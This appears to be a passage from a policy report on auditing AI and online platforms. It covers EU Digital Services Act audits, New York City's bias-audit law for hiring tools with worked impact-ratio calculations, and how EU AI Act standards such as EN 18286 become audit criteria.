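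Pornhub again refused to check the age of every visitor. It argued that such checks would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors.

Official guidelines help an auditor in this position because it can cite something other than its own opinion. FTI had given Pornhub the same rating the year before, when platforms did not yet commonly use the guidelines, so they were not decisive. They also do not bind the courts, which could interpret the duty differently. But they are public and the same for every platform, while a benchmark that a company writes for itself is neither.

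### Narrow audits and broad claims

Lam and colleagues argue that a narrow legal scope lets people measure and compare audits. The DSA reports partly support this. KPMG could compare 23 platforms because every auditor had worked through the same articles of the law. It could not have done so if each auditor had asked whether a platform was good for society.

However, the conclusions are comparable only to the extent that the criteria match. If one platform defines "undue delay" as seven days and another as 24 hours, their positive conclusions mean different things. BDO cautions that different acceptable benchmarks "can result in materially different measurements". KPMG also found that auditors used different testing methods and did not always disclose them.

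The main objection to narrow audits is that people read too much into the results. MSPoweruser's headline "Meta's DSA compliance reached '90%' across 54 evaluated sub-articles" is an example. The percentage gives a duty to publish contact details the same weight as a duty to protect children. It also covers only the "evaluated" provisions, which leaves out any on which the auditor reached no conclusion. In the first round, according to Albert, these included Facebook's and Instagram's duties on systemic risk.

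The regulator may judge the same company less favourably. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports preliminary findings that Meta had not given researchers adequate access to public data and had not given users a compliant way to report illegal content and challenge decisions. Even full compliance with the DSA would not show that a platform is safe. Scott and Jahangir point out that the reports do not address whether companies keep their users safe online.

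BDO tries to stop people reading too much into its report by stating that it is only for X, the Commission and the national regulator, and that BDO accepts no responsibility to anyone else unless it agrees in writing. Yet the DSA requires X to publish the report, so members of the public can read it but may have little recourse if they rely on it and it is wrong.

A broader audit would not avoid these difficulties. An auditor who had to give general assurance that a platform is "safe" would still need criteria, without even a vague law to take them from. Somebody would have to decide which harms count and how much of each is tolerable. If the company decided, it would have more freedom to choose criteria that favor it than it has under the DSA.

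It is better to keep the audit narrow and publish an equally narrow claim. The auditor of the program that marks down older applicants could not truthfully call it "certified fair", but could report that the employer met two legal duties, that the auditor took "in good time" to mean ten days, and that nobody examined how the program treats people over 50. DSA auditors already have to use a template that the Commission designed. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* announces a call for evidence for an evaluation of the Act, and the Commission could use that evaluation to require such a statement at the top of every report.

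## New York City's hiring law: a precise measure and what it left out

New York City's Local Law 144 requires far less judgement from auditors than the Digital Services Act does. Auditors count applicants, divide one percentage by another and report the result, without having to decide whether a company's measures are "reasonable" or "effective". The law is therefore a good test of how much precise wording alone can achieve in an audit.

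### Whom the law covers

The City Council passed the law in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since 5 July 2023. An employer or employment agency may use an automated employment decision tool only if the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that the tool will be used and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess.

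DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) answers common questions about the law. The law covers jobs based at least part-time at an office in the city and fully remote jobs attached to such an office. It applies to screening at any stage of hiring or promotion, but not to software that searches a bank of CVs for people who have not applied. Most employers lease their tools from a vendor. The vendor may arrange the audit, but only the employer breaks the law if no audit is done.

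The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this to mean that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. The law therefore covers a company that bases 40% of its hiring decision on a program's ranking of applicants and 30% on the interview, but not a company that uses the same program with those two weights reversed.

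The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

### How to calculate the impact ratio

The main result of a bias audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

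Suppose the ranking program picks applicants for interviews and the audit compares two groups:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 1.00 |
| Group B | 400 | 60 | 15% | 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75 |

Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls this "merely a rule of thumb" and not the legal standard for discrimination (quoted in Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). Group B's ratio is below 0.8, though four more selections would have raised it to that threshold.

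The ratio does not show whether the difference could be chance. A common way to check is a z-test, which divides the difference between the two rates by the variation one would expect from chance. Across both groups, the program selected 260 of 1,400 applicants, or 18.6%, so:

z = (0.20 − 0.15) ÷ √(0.186 × 0.814 × (1/1,000 + 1/400)) ≈ 2.17

If the program treated both groups alike, a difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time. Statisticians conventionally call a result significant when this probability is below 5%, which corresponds to a z above 1.96. With a tenth as many applicants, 20 of 100 in one group and 6 of 40 in the other, the ratio would still be 0.75, but z would be only 0.69, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance about half the time. The city requires the ratio but not the z-test.

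The auditor has to calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and report the group's size and selection rate. In DCWP's sample audit of a selection tool, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women. They account for 17 of the 2,571 applicants, so the auditor could have left out the only ratio low enough to attract attention.

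### No pass mark

DCWP's second sample audit covers a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33, far below four-fifths. The rule attaches no consequence to this figure, and DCWP confirms in its answers to common questions that employers must have the audit done but need not act on what it finds.

The employer with a ratio of 0.75 therefore complies if it publishes the number, gives the notices and repeats the audit every year. It can keep using the program unchanged, and so can an employer with a ratio of 0.33.

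Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, and DCWP refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights. A published ratio could help a rejected applicant bring such a claim. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), this design is meant to let applicants avoid employers whose tools look biased, which gives employers and vendors a reason to choose fairer tools. However, no federal body has promised to protect employers from liability for what they publish.

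A reasonable argument against making the four-fifths rule a pass mark is that if every group had to reach 0.8, fair tools would often fail by chance, especially at small companies. In the "culture fit" example, only 3 of the 12 Asian women scored above the median, and one more would have raised their ratio from 0.33 to 0.44. Two other groups in the same table have only four members each. A workable limit would need to combine the ratio with a significance test, and the city would have to decide how much of a difference to tolerate, which it did not do.

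### Fourteen criteria for one law

Lam and colleagues turned the law into 14 audit criteria, written for an auditor who checks a company's own analysis. The table compares these criteria with the city's rule.

| Criterion | What the company must show | Does the city's rule require it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Disparate impact** | | |
| Q.A | Which tool it analysed | Implied |
| Q.B | Which data it used, and why they are appropriate | Partly: the summary must explain the data, and justify any use of test data |
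| Q.C | Which demographic groups the data cover, and how it collected that information | Partly: the rule lists the groups |
| Q.D | What counts as a positive outcome, why, and which settings affect it | Partly: the rule defines selection but does not mention settings |
| Q.E | A metric that matches the selection rate or scoring rate | Yes |
| Q.F | Which groups the tool favours and disfavours | Yes, through the comparison with the top group |
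| Q.G | The impact ratios, their margins of error, and a reason for any ratio below 0.8 | Only the ratios |
| Q.H | Whether differences in selection rates are statistically significant | No |
| **Governance** | | |
| G.A | Someone is accountable for the risk of disparate impact | No |
| G.B | That party has defined duties and influence over changes to the product | No |
| G.C | That party has carried out those duties | No |
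| **Risk assessment** | | |
| R.A | It has assessed the tool's risks within the past year | No |
| R.B | It has identified the relevant risks of bias | No |
| R.C | It has evaluated those risks appropriately | No |

Even the disparate impact criteria go beyond the city's rule in places. Under Q.H, the company must use the z-test for samples of 30 or more and Fisher's exact test for smaller ones. The employer with a ratio of 0.75 would have to report its z of 2.17 and justify the disadvantage to Group B. It could still pass if the auditor accepted the justification, because these criteria do not limit the ratio either.

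The rule has no equivalent of the governance and risk criteria. Lam and colleagues include them because they think nobody can trust an impact ratio without knowing how the company produced it. They give the example of a hiring tool that displays candidates over several pages. Recruiters are much more likely to contact the people on the first page. A company that had assessed its risks would know this, and its auditor could then ask whether the impact ratio takes account of page position. An auditor who saw only the final figures might approve a ratio of 0.95 for "candidates displayed" even if nearly everyone on the first page was a man.

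This is a good reason to want the extra criteria, but it does not make them part of the law. Suppose an employer calculates its ratios correctly, publishes them and gives every notice, but has never written a risk assessment. DCWP would have no grounds for a penalty, yet the employer would fail Lam and colleagues' audit because the audit's criteria are stricter than the law. The rule lists what a bias audit must contain "at a minimum", so an auditor is free to add more, but would be wrong to report a failure on the added criteria as a failure to comply with the law.

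A company could also satisfy all 14 criteria and still break the law, because none of them covers the notice to candidates or the summary on the employer's website. The criteria omit these because a vendor often commissions the audit before its customers have published anything. As a result, a pass on these criteria cannot show that a particular employer complies.

An auditor could avoid both problems by reporting two results, one on whether the calculations follow the city's rule and another on whether the company's governance and risk assessment give readers reason to trust those calculations. But a company that dislikes the second part can still hire an auditor who checks only the calculations.

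### Faults in the measure

Many hiring tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the city compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue that this metric cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the score distribution. They worked at Holistic AI, a firm that carries out these audits.

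In a hypothetical case, a tool scores 200 men and 200 women, and 100 of each score above the median. An auditor who followed the rule exactly would publish a perfect impact ratio of 1.00. But the employer interviews only the 40 people with the highest scores, 36 men and 4 women. That is 18% of the men and 2% of the women, which would give a ratio of 0.11.

The formula has also proved unclear in practice. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every bias audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, by 11 auditing organisations. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1. That should be impossible, because no group can have a higher selection rate than the most selected group. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparator. If an auditor rules out a tiny group with a 40%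 selection rate as the comparator, but still divides its rate by the next group's 20%, the tiny group's impact ratio is 2.0.

Missing data cause more uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. The rule requires auditors to count these people but leaves them out of the ratios. Suppose another 100 people applied in the worked example without stating their group. If all of them belonged to Group B and the program rejected them all, the group's selection rate would be 60 of 500, or 12%, and its ratio would fall to 0.60. If the program selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.60.

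Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They concede that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. Even if the lower figure is right, readers often cannot tell from the published ratio which side of the four-fifths line a group is on.

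The rule also lets an auditor combine data from several employers, even if they hired for different kinds of jobs. A hospital could publish ratios based mostly on applications to engineering firms, provided that it contributed its own data or had never used the tool before. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, for which DCWP has set no requirements. Sixteen percent of the reports used test data. In at least one, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the ratios did not measure how the tool treats people.

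Some omissions would remain even with perfect data. The required groups cover race, ethnicity and sex, but not age, disability or pregnancy, so a program that marks down everyone over 50 can still have an impact ratio of 1.00 for every group in the table. The rule also leaves open whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. An audit of the tool alone will miss recruiters routinely ignoring its recommendations of women.

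These are faults in the criteria. An honest employer with a diligent auditor would run into every one of them.

### Employers decide whether they are covered

About five months after enforcement began, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices about the use of a tool from 13 (3%).

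The findings do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might give its score too little weight for the law to apply. It might have sent its notices by email, or commissioned an audit and then decided that publishing the result was too risky. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They cite an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Like the earlier evidence, this large gap suggests that many covered tools had no public audit. It is not a rate of violation, because much of that software may fall outside the law.

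The rule's definition is fairly clear. An auditor could ask for a company's hiring policy and check whether the program's score counts for more than the interview. But nobody independent has to make this check. Employers decide for themselves whether the rule covers them, and an auditor normally gets involved only after an employer has decided that it does.

The same discretion probably makes the published results look better than the tools are. An employer that finds a ratio of 0.5 has good reason not to publish it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for one continuing violation at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case can cost far more. They suggest that employers' discretion may explain why nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8.

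Gerchick and colleagues counted audits and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8, whereas the earlier study counted individual ratios. By Gerchick and colleagues' account, the earlier study covered 386 ratios in 13 distinct reports, and 96% of them exceeded 0.8. The remaining 4% would still average slightly more than one low ratio per report, so the two findings could describe much the same evidence even though they seem to conflict.

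For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime. They blame unclear definitions, among other things. Auditors also had difficulty getting the data they needed. The law puts its duties on employers, but vendors usually hold the model and the records. Some interviewees feared that the room for interpretation would let bad actors pick favourable data. The study also examined public comments on the draft rules and, as Gerchick and colleagues summarise it, showed how industry lobbying influenced the definition of covered tools and the omission of groups such as disabled applicants.

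Interviews with sixteen people cannot show how common each problem was. But they do describe what access the auditors had, which few of the published reports do.

### Weak enforcement, and what changed in 2026

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its own checks.

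In a review of 32 companies, DCWP had found one case of non-compliance. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential cases. These are only potential cases because the Comptroller's staff faced the same problem as the students when a website showed no audit. Still, both teams were judging the same law, so the difference suggests that DCWP missed a good deal that others could see.

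*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article on a vendor's website, reports that the department received only two complaints in two years. The article adds that when the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to report a problem, only three reached the right place. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. A rejected applicant is also unlikely to complain about a missing notice, because the notice would have told her that a program had assessed her.

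DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that DCWP agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The department also got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) says that by November 2026, ten months into the job, Levine had more money and staff and had made the department more aggressive in general. The city was also working on a broader strategy for AI's effects on workers and consumers, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

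Better enforcement could reveal much of what employers' discretion has hidden. DCWP could establish which companies the law covers by asking how they weigh a program's score, and a central public register, which Gerchick and colleagues recommend, would let applicants find the audit results. But even full enforcement of this law would not make the employer with a ratio of 0.75 change its program, or require anyone to calculate a ratio for applicants over 50.

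Illinois, by contrast, requires notice and prohibits the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, under amendments to its Human Rights Act in force since 1 January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). An Illinois employer cannot comply merely by publishing a bad result. However, an auditor there would first have to establish which results count as discriminatory, which New York City's auditors never have to do.

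## How the EU AI Act is turned into criteria

For high-risk systems, the articles of the EU AI Act state the result a provider must achieve, and the EU relies on technical standards for the detail. The Act gives no formulas for these systems, whereas New York City put its formula in the rule, so an auditor there can start calculating straight away.

EU product law has long set general requirements and relied on standards for the specific tests. The law on toys, for example, forbids parts that a small child could choke on. Under a European standard, a part fails if it fits inside a cylinder of a fixed size, so a factory and an inspector in different countries will get the same result when they check the same part. For AI, somebody first has to develop such tests.

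### From a legal article to a cited standard

The table follows EN 18286, the standard on quality management, which was the first AI Act standard to get through the whole process.

| Step | What happens | Dates for EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on particular requirements | May 2023, revised in June 2025 |
| Drafting | Experts in the joint committee JTC 21 write the text, while Commission officials observe and advise | Up to October 2025 |
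| Enquiry | National standards bodies collect public comments and vote on the draft | From late 2025 |
| Formal vote | National bodies vote on the final text | Closed on 11 June 2026 |
| Publication | CEN and CENELEC publish the standard | July 2026 |
| Review | The Commission compares the standard with the law | Completed by October 2026 |
| Citation | The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal | October 2026 |

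The process took nearly three and a half years. The Commission made its first request more than a year before the Act reached the Official Journal, so the committee began writing criteria for a law whose wording could still change. According to the European Parliament, the original deadline for the standards was April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed it and a second deadline in August 2025.

The European Commission asked for standards in ten areas, listed in its *General FAQ*. Eight concern the AI system: risk management, data, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The other two are the provider's quality management and the conformity assessment.

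To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 that an AI standard could skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well. The committee would then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure "exceptional and temporary". It could save months, but a mistake that a trade union spotted during the enquiry might still appear in the first edition. EN 18286 apparently did not skip the formal vote, since iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an entry in an online standards shop, records one.

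In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the whole standardisation system. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the changes would make the system faster and give smaller companies more representation. These aims may conflict, because a company with one expert needs more time to read a draft than a company with twenty.

After its review, the European Commission cites a standard only if the standard meets the legal requirements. If it does, EU law requires the Commission to publish the reference without delay.

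The Commission can also cite a standard with a restriction, so that part of the text does not carry the legal benefit. A provider that followed the restricted part would have to show in some other way that it complies.

### What the presumption of conformity proves

Suppose the provider of a program that ranks job applicants follows a cited harmonised standard on data quality, and an authority suspects that the program breaks Article 10 of the Act. The European Commission explains that the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the authority. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider that does not follow the standard can still comply with the Act, but it would have to show by other means that its data are good enough.

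The authority can overcome the presumption in two ways. It can show that the provider did not follow the standard, in which case the presumption never arose. Or it can accept that the provider followed the standard and prove that the program still breaks the law. The second is harder because the authority has to argue that a standard the Commission has reviewed and approved is inadequate in this case.

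The presumption therefore determines who has to prove what, but adds no evidence about the program. In the example of the 100 imaginary programs, 20 passed the criteria but broke the law. If those criteria had come from a cited standard, the providers of those 20 programs would start any dispute with the presumption in their favor.

The presumption also applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. A provider that followed a standard on logging could not rely on the presumption in a dispute about accuracy. The presumption also would not settle a rejected applicant's discrimination claim, because the AI Act does not replace the laws against discrimination.

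Most providers will probably follow the standards, even though they are voluntary. A small company would need a good reason to develop its own method and defend it before an authority when it could follow a recognised standard. The standards are therefore likely to become the working criteria for the Act.

### EN 18286 and the provider's own limits

The new standard EN 18286 has a considerably narrower legal effect than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* claims when it says "This standard changes everything". Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists the citation as Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, effective 14 October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced it five days later.

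A harmonised standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the law. Annex ZA of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the enquiry draft, lists all thirteen points of Article 17(1), on the quality management system; the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires the provider to draw up technical documentation; and Article 72, on monitoring a system after its release.

Two entries in the draft annex limit this coverage. Under the first, the provider gets the presumption for risk management, one of the thirteen points, only if its risk management system complies with Article 9, which EN 18286 does not cover. Under the second, the draft does not cover Article 17(2), under which quality management should be proportionate to the provider's size. A company with five employees therefore cannot presume that its simplified quality management is enough.

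Even the presumption for Article 17 may be open to argument. In its revised request, the European Commission describes the presumption as applying to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, while the draft annex also includes Article 17. A provider that relies on EN 18286 in court may need to show that the presumption covers Article 17.

#### What the draft says about testing

Under the October 2025 draft, the provider has to translate the law into requirements for its own AI system. These must be complete, unambiguous, verifiable and consistent with each other. The provider then writes test plans that use "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" to determine whether the results are acceptable.

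This is good advice for anyone writing audit criteria, and it resembles what the IAASB asks of accountants. But the draft leaves the provider to write the criteria. It sets no accuracy threshold, minimum test dataset size or maximum difference between groups.

Imagine two companies that each sell a ranking program. Both test it by checking how often it agrees with experienced recruiters about which of two applicants is better:

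| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Limit that the company set | 60% | 90% |
| Result of the test | 65% | 88% |
| Outcome under the company's own test plan | Pass | Fail |

Company B's program agrees with recruiters much more often, yet only Company A's program passes. Both companies could have excellent quality management, and Company B's may even be better, since its own tests revealed a shortfall that it now has to deal with.

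The provider's tests must follow best practice and be reproducible, and its requirements must reflect the law, so Company A would struggle to defend a limit of 5%. An examiner could also ask why it chose 60%. But if the company gave a plausible reason, the examiner would have no figure in the draft to contradict it with.

The draft of EN 18286 defines "quality" as compliance with the AI Act, whereas in ISO 9001, the best-known standard on quality management, quality includes what customers expect. EN 18286 thus helps a provider organise its compliance, but the provider still has to find out elsewhere what Articles 9 to 15 require.

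The draft also does not require consultation. In an example about recruitment software, it calls consulting workers and their representatives "essential", but the clause itself says only that the provider "should consider" consulting interested parties. In standards, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement, so a provider could still conform without consulting any workers.

#### The case for a management-system standard

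Such a standard is useful because a test result describes only one version of a system, which the provider may retrain a month later. Under the draft, the provider has to keep monitoring the system, find the causes of faults and review its own procedures if an investigation into a serious incident shows they were inadequate. A company that does this conscientiously will probably build better systems than one that doesn't.

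Fixed limits that cover all high-risk systems would also be hard to write. A limit that suits exam scoring may make no sense for a program that sorts CVs. EN 18286 applies to every sector, which is largely why it describes procedures but not results.

The phrase "conforms to EN 18286" on a brochure describes how the provider runs its business, but a buyer could mistake it for a statement about the product. A hospital or an employer would have to look at the provider's test results to learn how often the program is wrong.

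### The standards that are still missing

The standards that cover the AI system itself in more detail are unfinished. The European Parliament reported in October 2026 that all the standards except EN 18286 were still in development. The table combines that report, the links between standards and articles of the Act in the draft of EN 18286, and the list of drafts in Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

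| Subject | Standard | Part of the AI Act | Stage in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Article 17 | Published and cited |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Article 9 | In development |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | Article 10 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Article 10 | In development |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Articles 12 to 14 | In development |
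| Accuracy and robustness | Part 2 of prEN 18229 in the 2025 plan | Article 15 | In development, with its number uncertain |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Article 15 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Article 43 | In development |

In October 2025, part 2 of prEN 18229 was going to cover accuracy and robustness. In Luxembourg's list of July 2026, it covers transparency instead, and the list has no main standard on accuracy. The list does include one draft on evaluating computer vision systems and another on evaluating systems that process language. A provider could use these to work out how to measure errors in those fields, but neither draft fits a ranking program that works from tables of grades and job histories.

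The standards also depend on each other. The draft of EN 18286 refers providers to the standards on risk management and accuracy, which are unfinished. The dataset standard builds on the bias standard, so a delay to the bias standard could also delay the dataset standard.

As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers of these models to a voluntary code of practice, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

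### Common specifications as a fallback

Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can issue its own technical rules, called common specifications. It may do so if the standards bodies refuse its request for a standard, miss the deadline or deliver something that does not match the request, or if a standard does not adequately address fundamental rights. In each case, it can act only if no cited standard covers the requirement in question and none is expected within a reasonable time.

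Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. They are somewhat harder to depart from, because a provider that does so must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard that covers the same requirement, it must repeal the specifications or the overlapping parts.

This fallback has advantages for an auditor. The Commission would publish the text as EU legislation, so anyone could read, copy and quote it for free. The Commission would also have to take responsibility for any limits in the text, whereas it can now describe the drafting of standards as a private activity.

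The missed deadlines meet one of the conditions for adopting a common specification. But the Commission would still have to conclude that no standard will arrive within a reasonable time, which would be awkward because it is paying for the work of the standards committee, JTC 21. It would also need technical expertise, most of which is in that committee. And a common specification could be just as vague as a standard, because the Commission and the member states would face the same disagreement about how many errors to tolerate.

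### Who carries out the assessment

For stand-alone systems with the sensitive purposes in Annex III, there are two procedures for conformity assessment:

| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who assesses the system** | The provider | An outside organisation, usually of the provider's choice |
| **What they examine** | The quality management system, the technical documentation, and whether the development and monitoring of the system match that documentation | The quality management system and the technical documentation |
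| **Tests by an outsider** | None required | The notified body can examine the data and run its own tests if the provider's tests do not satisfy it |
| **Result** | The provider's signed declaration of conformity | A certificate that lasts up to four years, followed by the provider's declaration |
| **Later checks** | The provider's own monitoring, and inspections by the authorities | The same, plus periodic audits by the notified body |

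Most systems in Annex III, including hiring tools, go through internal control. The provider checks its own system, signs the declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product. It must show its technical documentation to the authorities on request but need not publish it.

The exception is biometrics, such as face recognition, where a provider may choose internal control only if it has applied cited standards or common specifications. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, at least for the parts that the standards leave open or the Commission has restricted. No cited standard yet covers the main requirements in Articles 9 to 15, so a provider of face recognition could not rely on internal control if the duties applied today.

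Providers of hiring tools assess their own systems whether or not standards exist, even if they had to decide what "appropriate" means without any official guidance. For face recognition, the Act calls for an outside assessor when standards are missing.

AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that the law on those products already requires, and the outside body that examines the device also considers the AI Act's requirements. An independent examiner would therefore usually assess a melanoma program, but not a program that ranks job applicants.

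#### Is internal control an audit?

Researchers at the Weizenbaum Institute, a German centre for research on the digital society, argue that this kind of assessment is not an independent audit. They are clearly right under the accountants' definition, which requires three separate parties. Under internal control, the company responsible for the system also examines it, so the people who rely on the result, such as employers and applicants, have only the company's word for it.

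The missing standards make this worse. Company A could choose a minimum of 60%, run the test, find that its program scored 65% and declare that it complies with the Act. The company would be judging its own product at each stage, and no outsider would have to look at the result before the program affected applicants.

The main arguments for self-assessment are about capacity and cost. The Act's recitals cite professional certifiers' limited experience with these kinds of risk, and present self-assessment as the general rule for at least an initial phase. The recitals of the later amending law support the capacity argument by acknowledging that member states were late in setting up their frameworks for conformity assessment.

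As a hypothetical example of a shortage, if 2,000 high-risk systems needed an outside assessment and ten notified bodies could each handle 40 a year, the last provider in the queue would wait five years. The bodies could hire more people, but they would have to compete for experts with AI developers, who can usually pay more.

Outside assessments would also cost small companies proportionately more. A provider has to repeat the conformity assessment whenever it substantially modifies a system, and software changes far more often than a toy. A company that made two such changes a year would have to pay for two assessments or put off improvements.

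These are sound reasons to start with self-assessment, but not to keep it permanently, since certifiers will gain experience and the authorities will learn which systems cause problems. Toy makers may also assess their own products if they follow cited standards that cover the relevant requirements. That works fairly well because an inspector can later drop the same part into the same cylinder. An inspector could also repeat Company A's test and get 65% again, but would still have to decide whether 60% was a lawful limit.

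Self-assessment does leave a record. If applicants complain, the authority can demand the documentation and see which limits the provider chose and why. This helps only if the authority has enough staff to review it, and New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law is a reason to doubt that it will.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to begin. It delayed those duties by 16 months and the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products by a year.

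Delays to standards and national supervision had made compliance a heavier burden than the European Union expected. Without standards, every provider would have had to work out for itself what the Act requires. Large companies could have paid lawyers and engineers to do this, while small ones would have had to guess. Authorities and notified bodies would have had no shared text for judging the results.

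The Commission originally proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support tools, according to a summary on the Austrian Parliament's website. The final law has fixed dates instead.

Fixed dates are probably the better choice. Under the original plan, slow work in JTC 21 could have delayed the law, and the committee includes many people whose employers would benefit from a delay. But the duties will now begin in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready.

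EN 18286 took about a year to get from its enquiry draft to the Official Journal. At the same speed, a draft that entered its enquiry in December 2026 would reach the Journal just as the duties began, leaving providers no time to redesign anything. Skipping the formal vote could save some months but would leave known faults in the first edition.

The main criticism of the postponement is that it changed the dates but not the central requirements. Article 15 still requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Article 9 still requires the provider to reduce risk to an acceptable level. The amending law did make some other changes, such as narrowing the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient, and softening the duty to ensure that staff understand AI.

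The delay means that people who apply for jobs or loans must wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection. Its benefit depends on what JTC 21 produces in that time. If the remaining standards contain limits and test methods, providers and auditors will be much better off than they would have been in August 2026. If the standards follow the draft of EN 18286 and leave each provider to set its own limits, an auditor in December 2027 will have more text to work with but will find it about as hard to decide whether a program is accurate enough.

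## Where the AI Act's wording does not settle an audit

Some duties in the AI Act work as audit criteria without any standard. For example, the provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so an auditor can look for the figure there. It is much harder to establish whether the figure is good enough. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, separates these two kinds of question. Whether the provider has documented its error rates or completed a robustness test is a yes-or-no question. The auditor has to judge the context to decide whether the accuracy thresholds suit the system's use or whether the tests were thorough.

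The table sorts the gaps in the Act by what is missing.

| Missing from the Act | Its wording | A question this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold | "an appropriate level of accuracy" (Article 15) | Is 88% enough for a program that ranks job applicants? |
| A method | "as resilient as possible" regarding errors and faults (Article 15) | Which faults should a tester introduce, and how many? |
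| A clear scope | No "significant risk of harm" (Article 6) | Do the high-risk duties apply to this program at all? |
| A choice between values | Biases likely to "lead to discrimination" (Article 10) | Which measure of fairness counts? |
| A decision-maker | Remaining risk that "is judged to be acceptable" (Article 9) | Who judges? |

The AI Act does not say how much risk is "acceptable" or who decides. Calling a risk acceptable also involves an unstated choice about whose safety matters most.

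### Methods, scope and the missing judge

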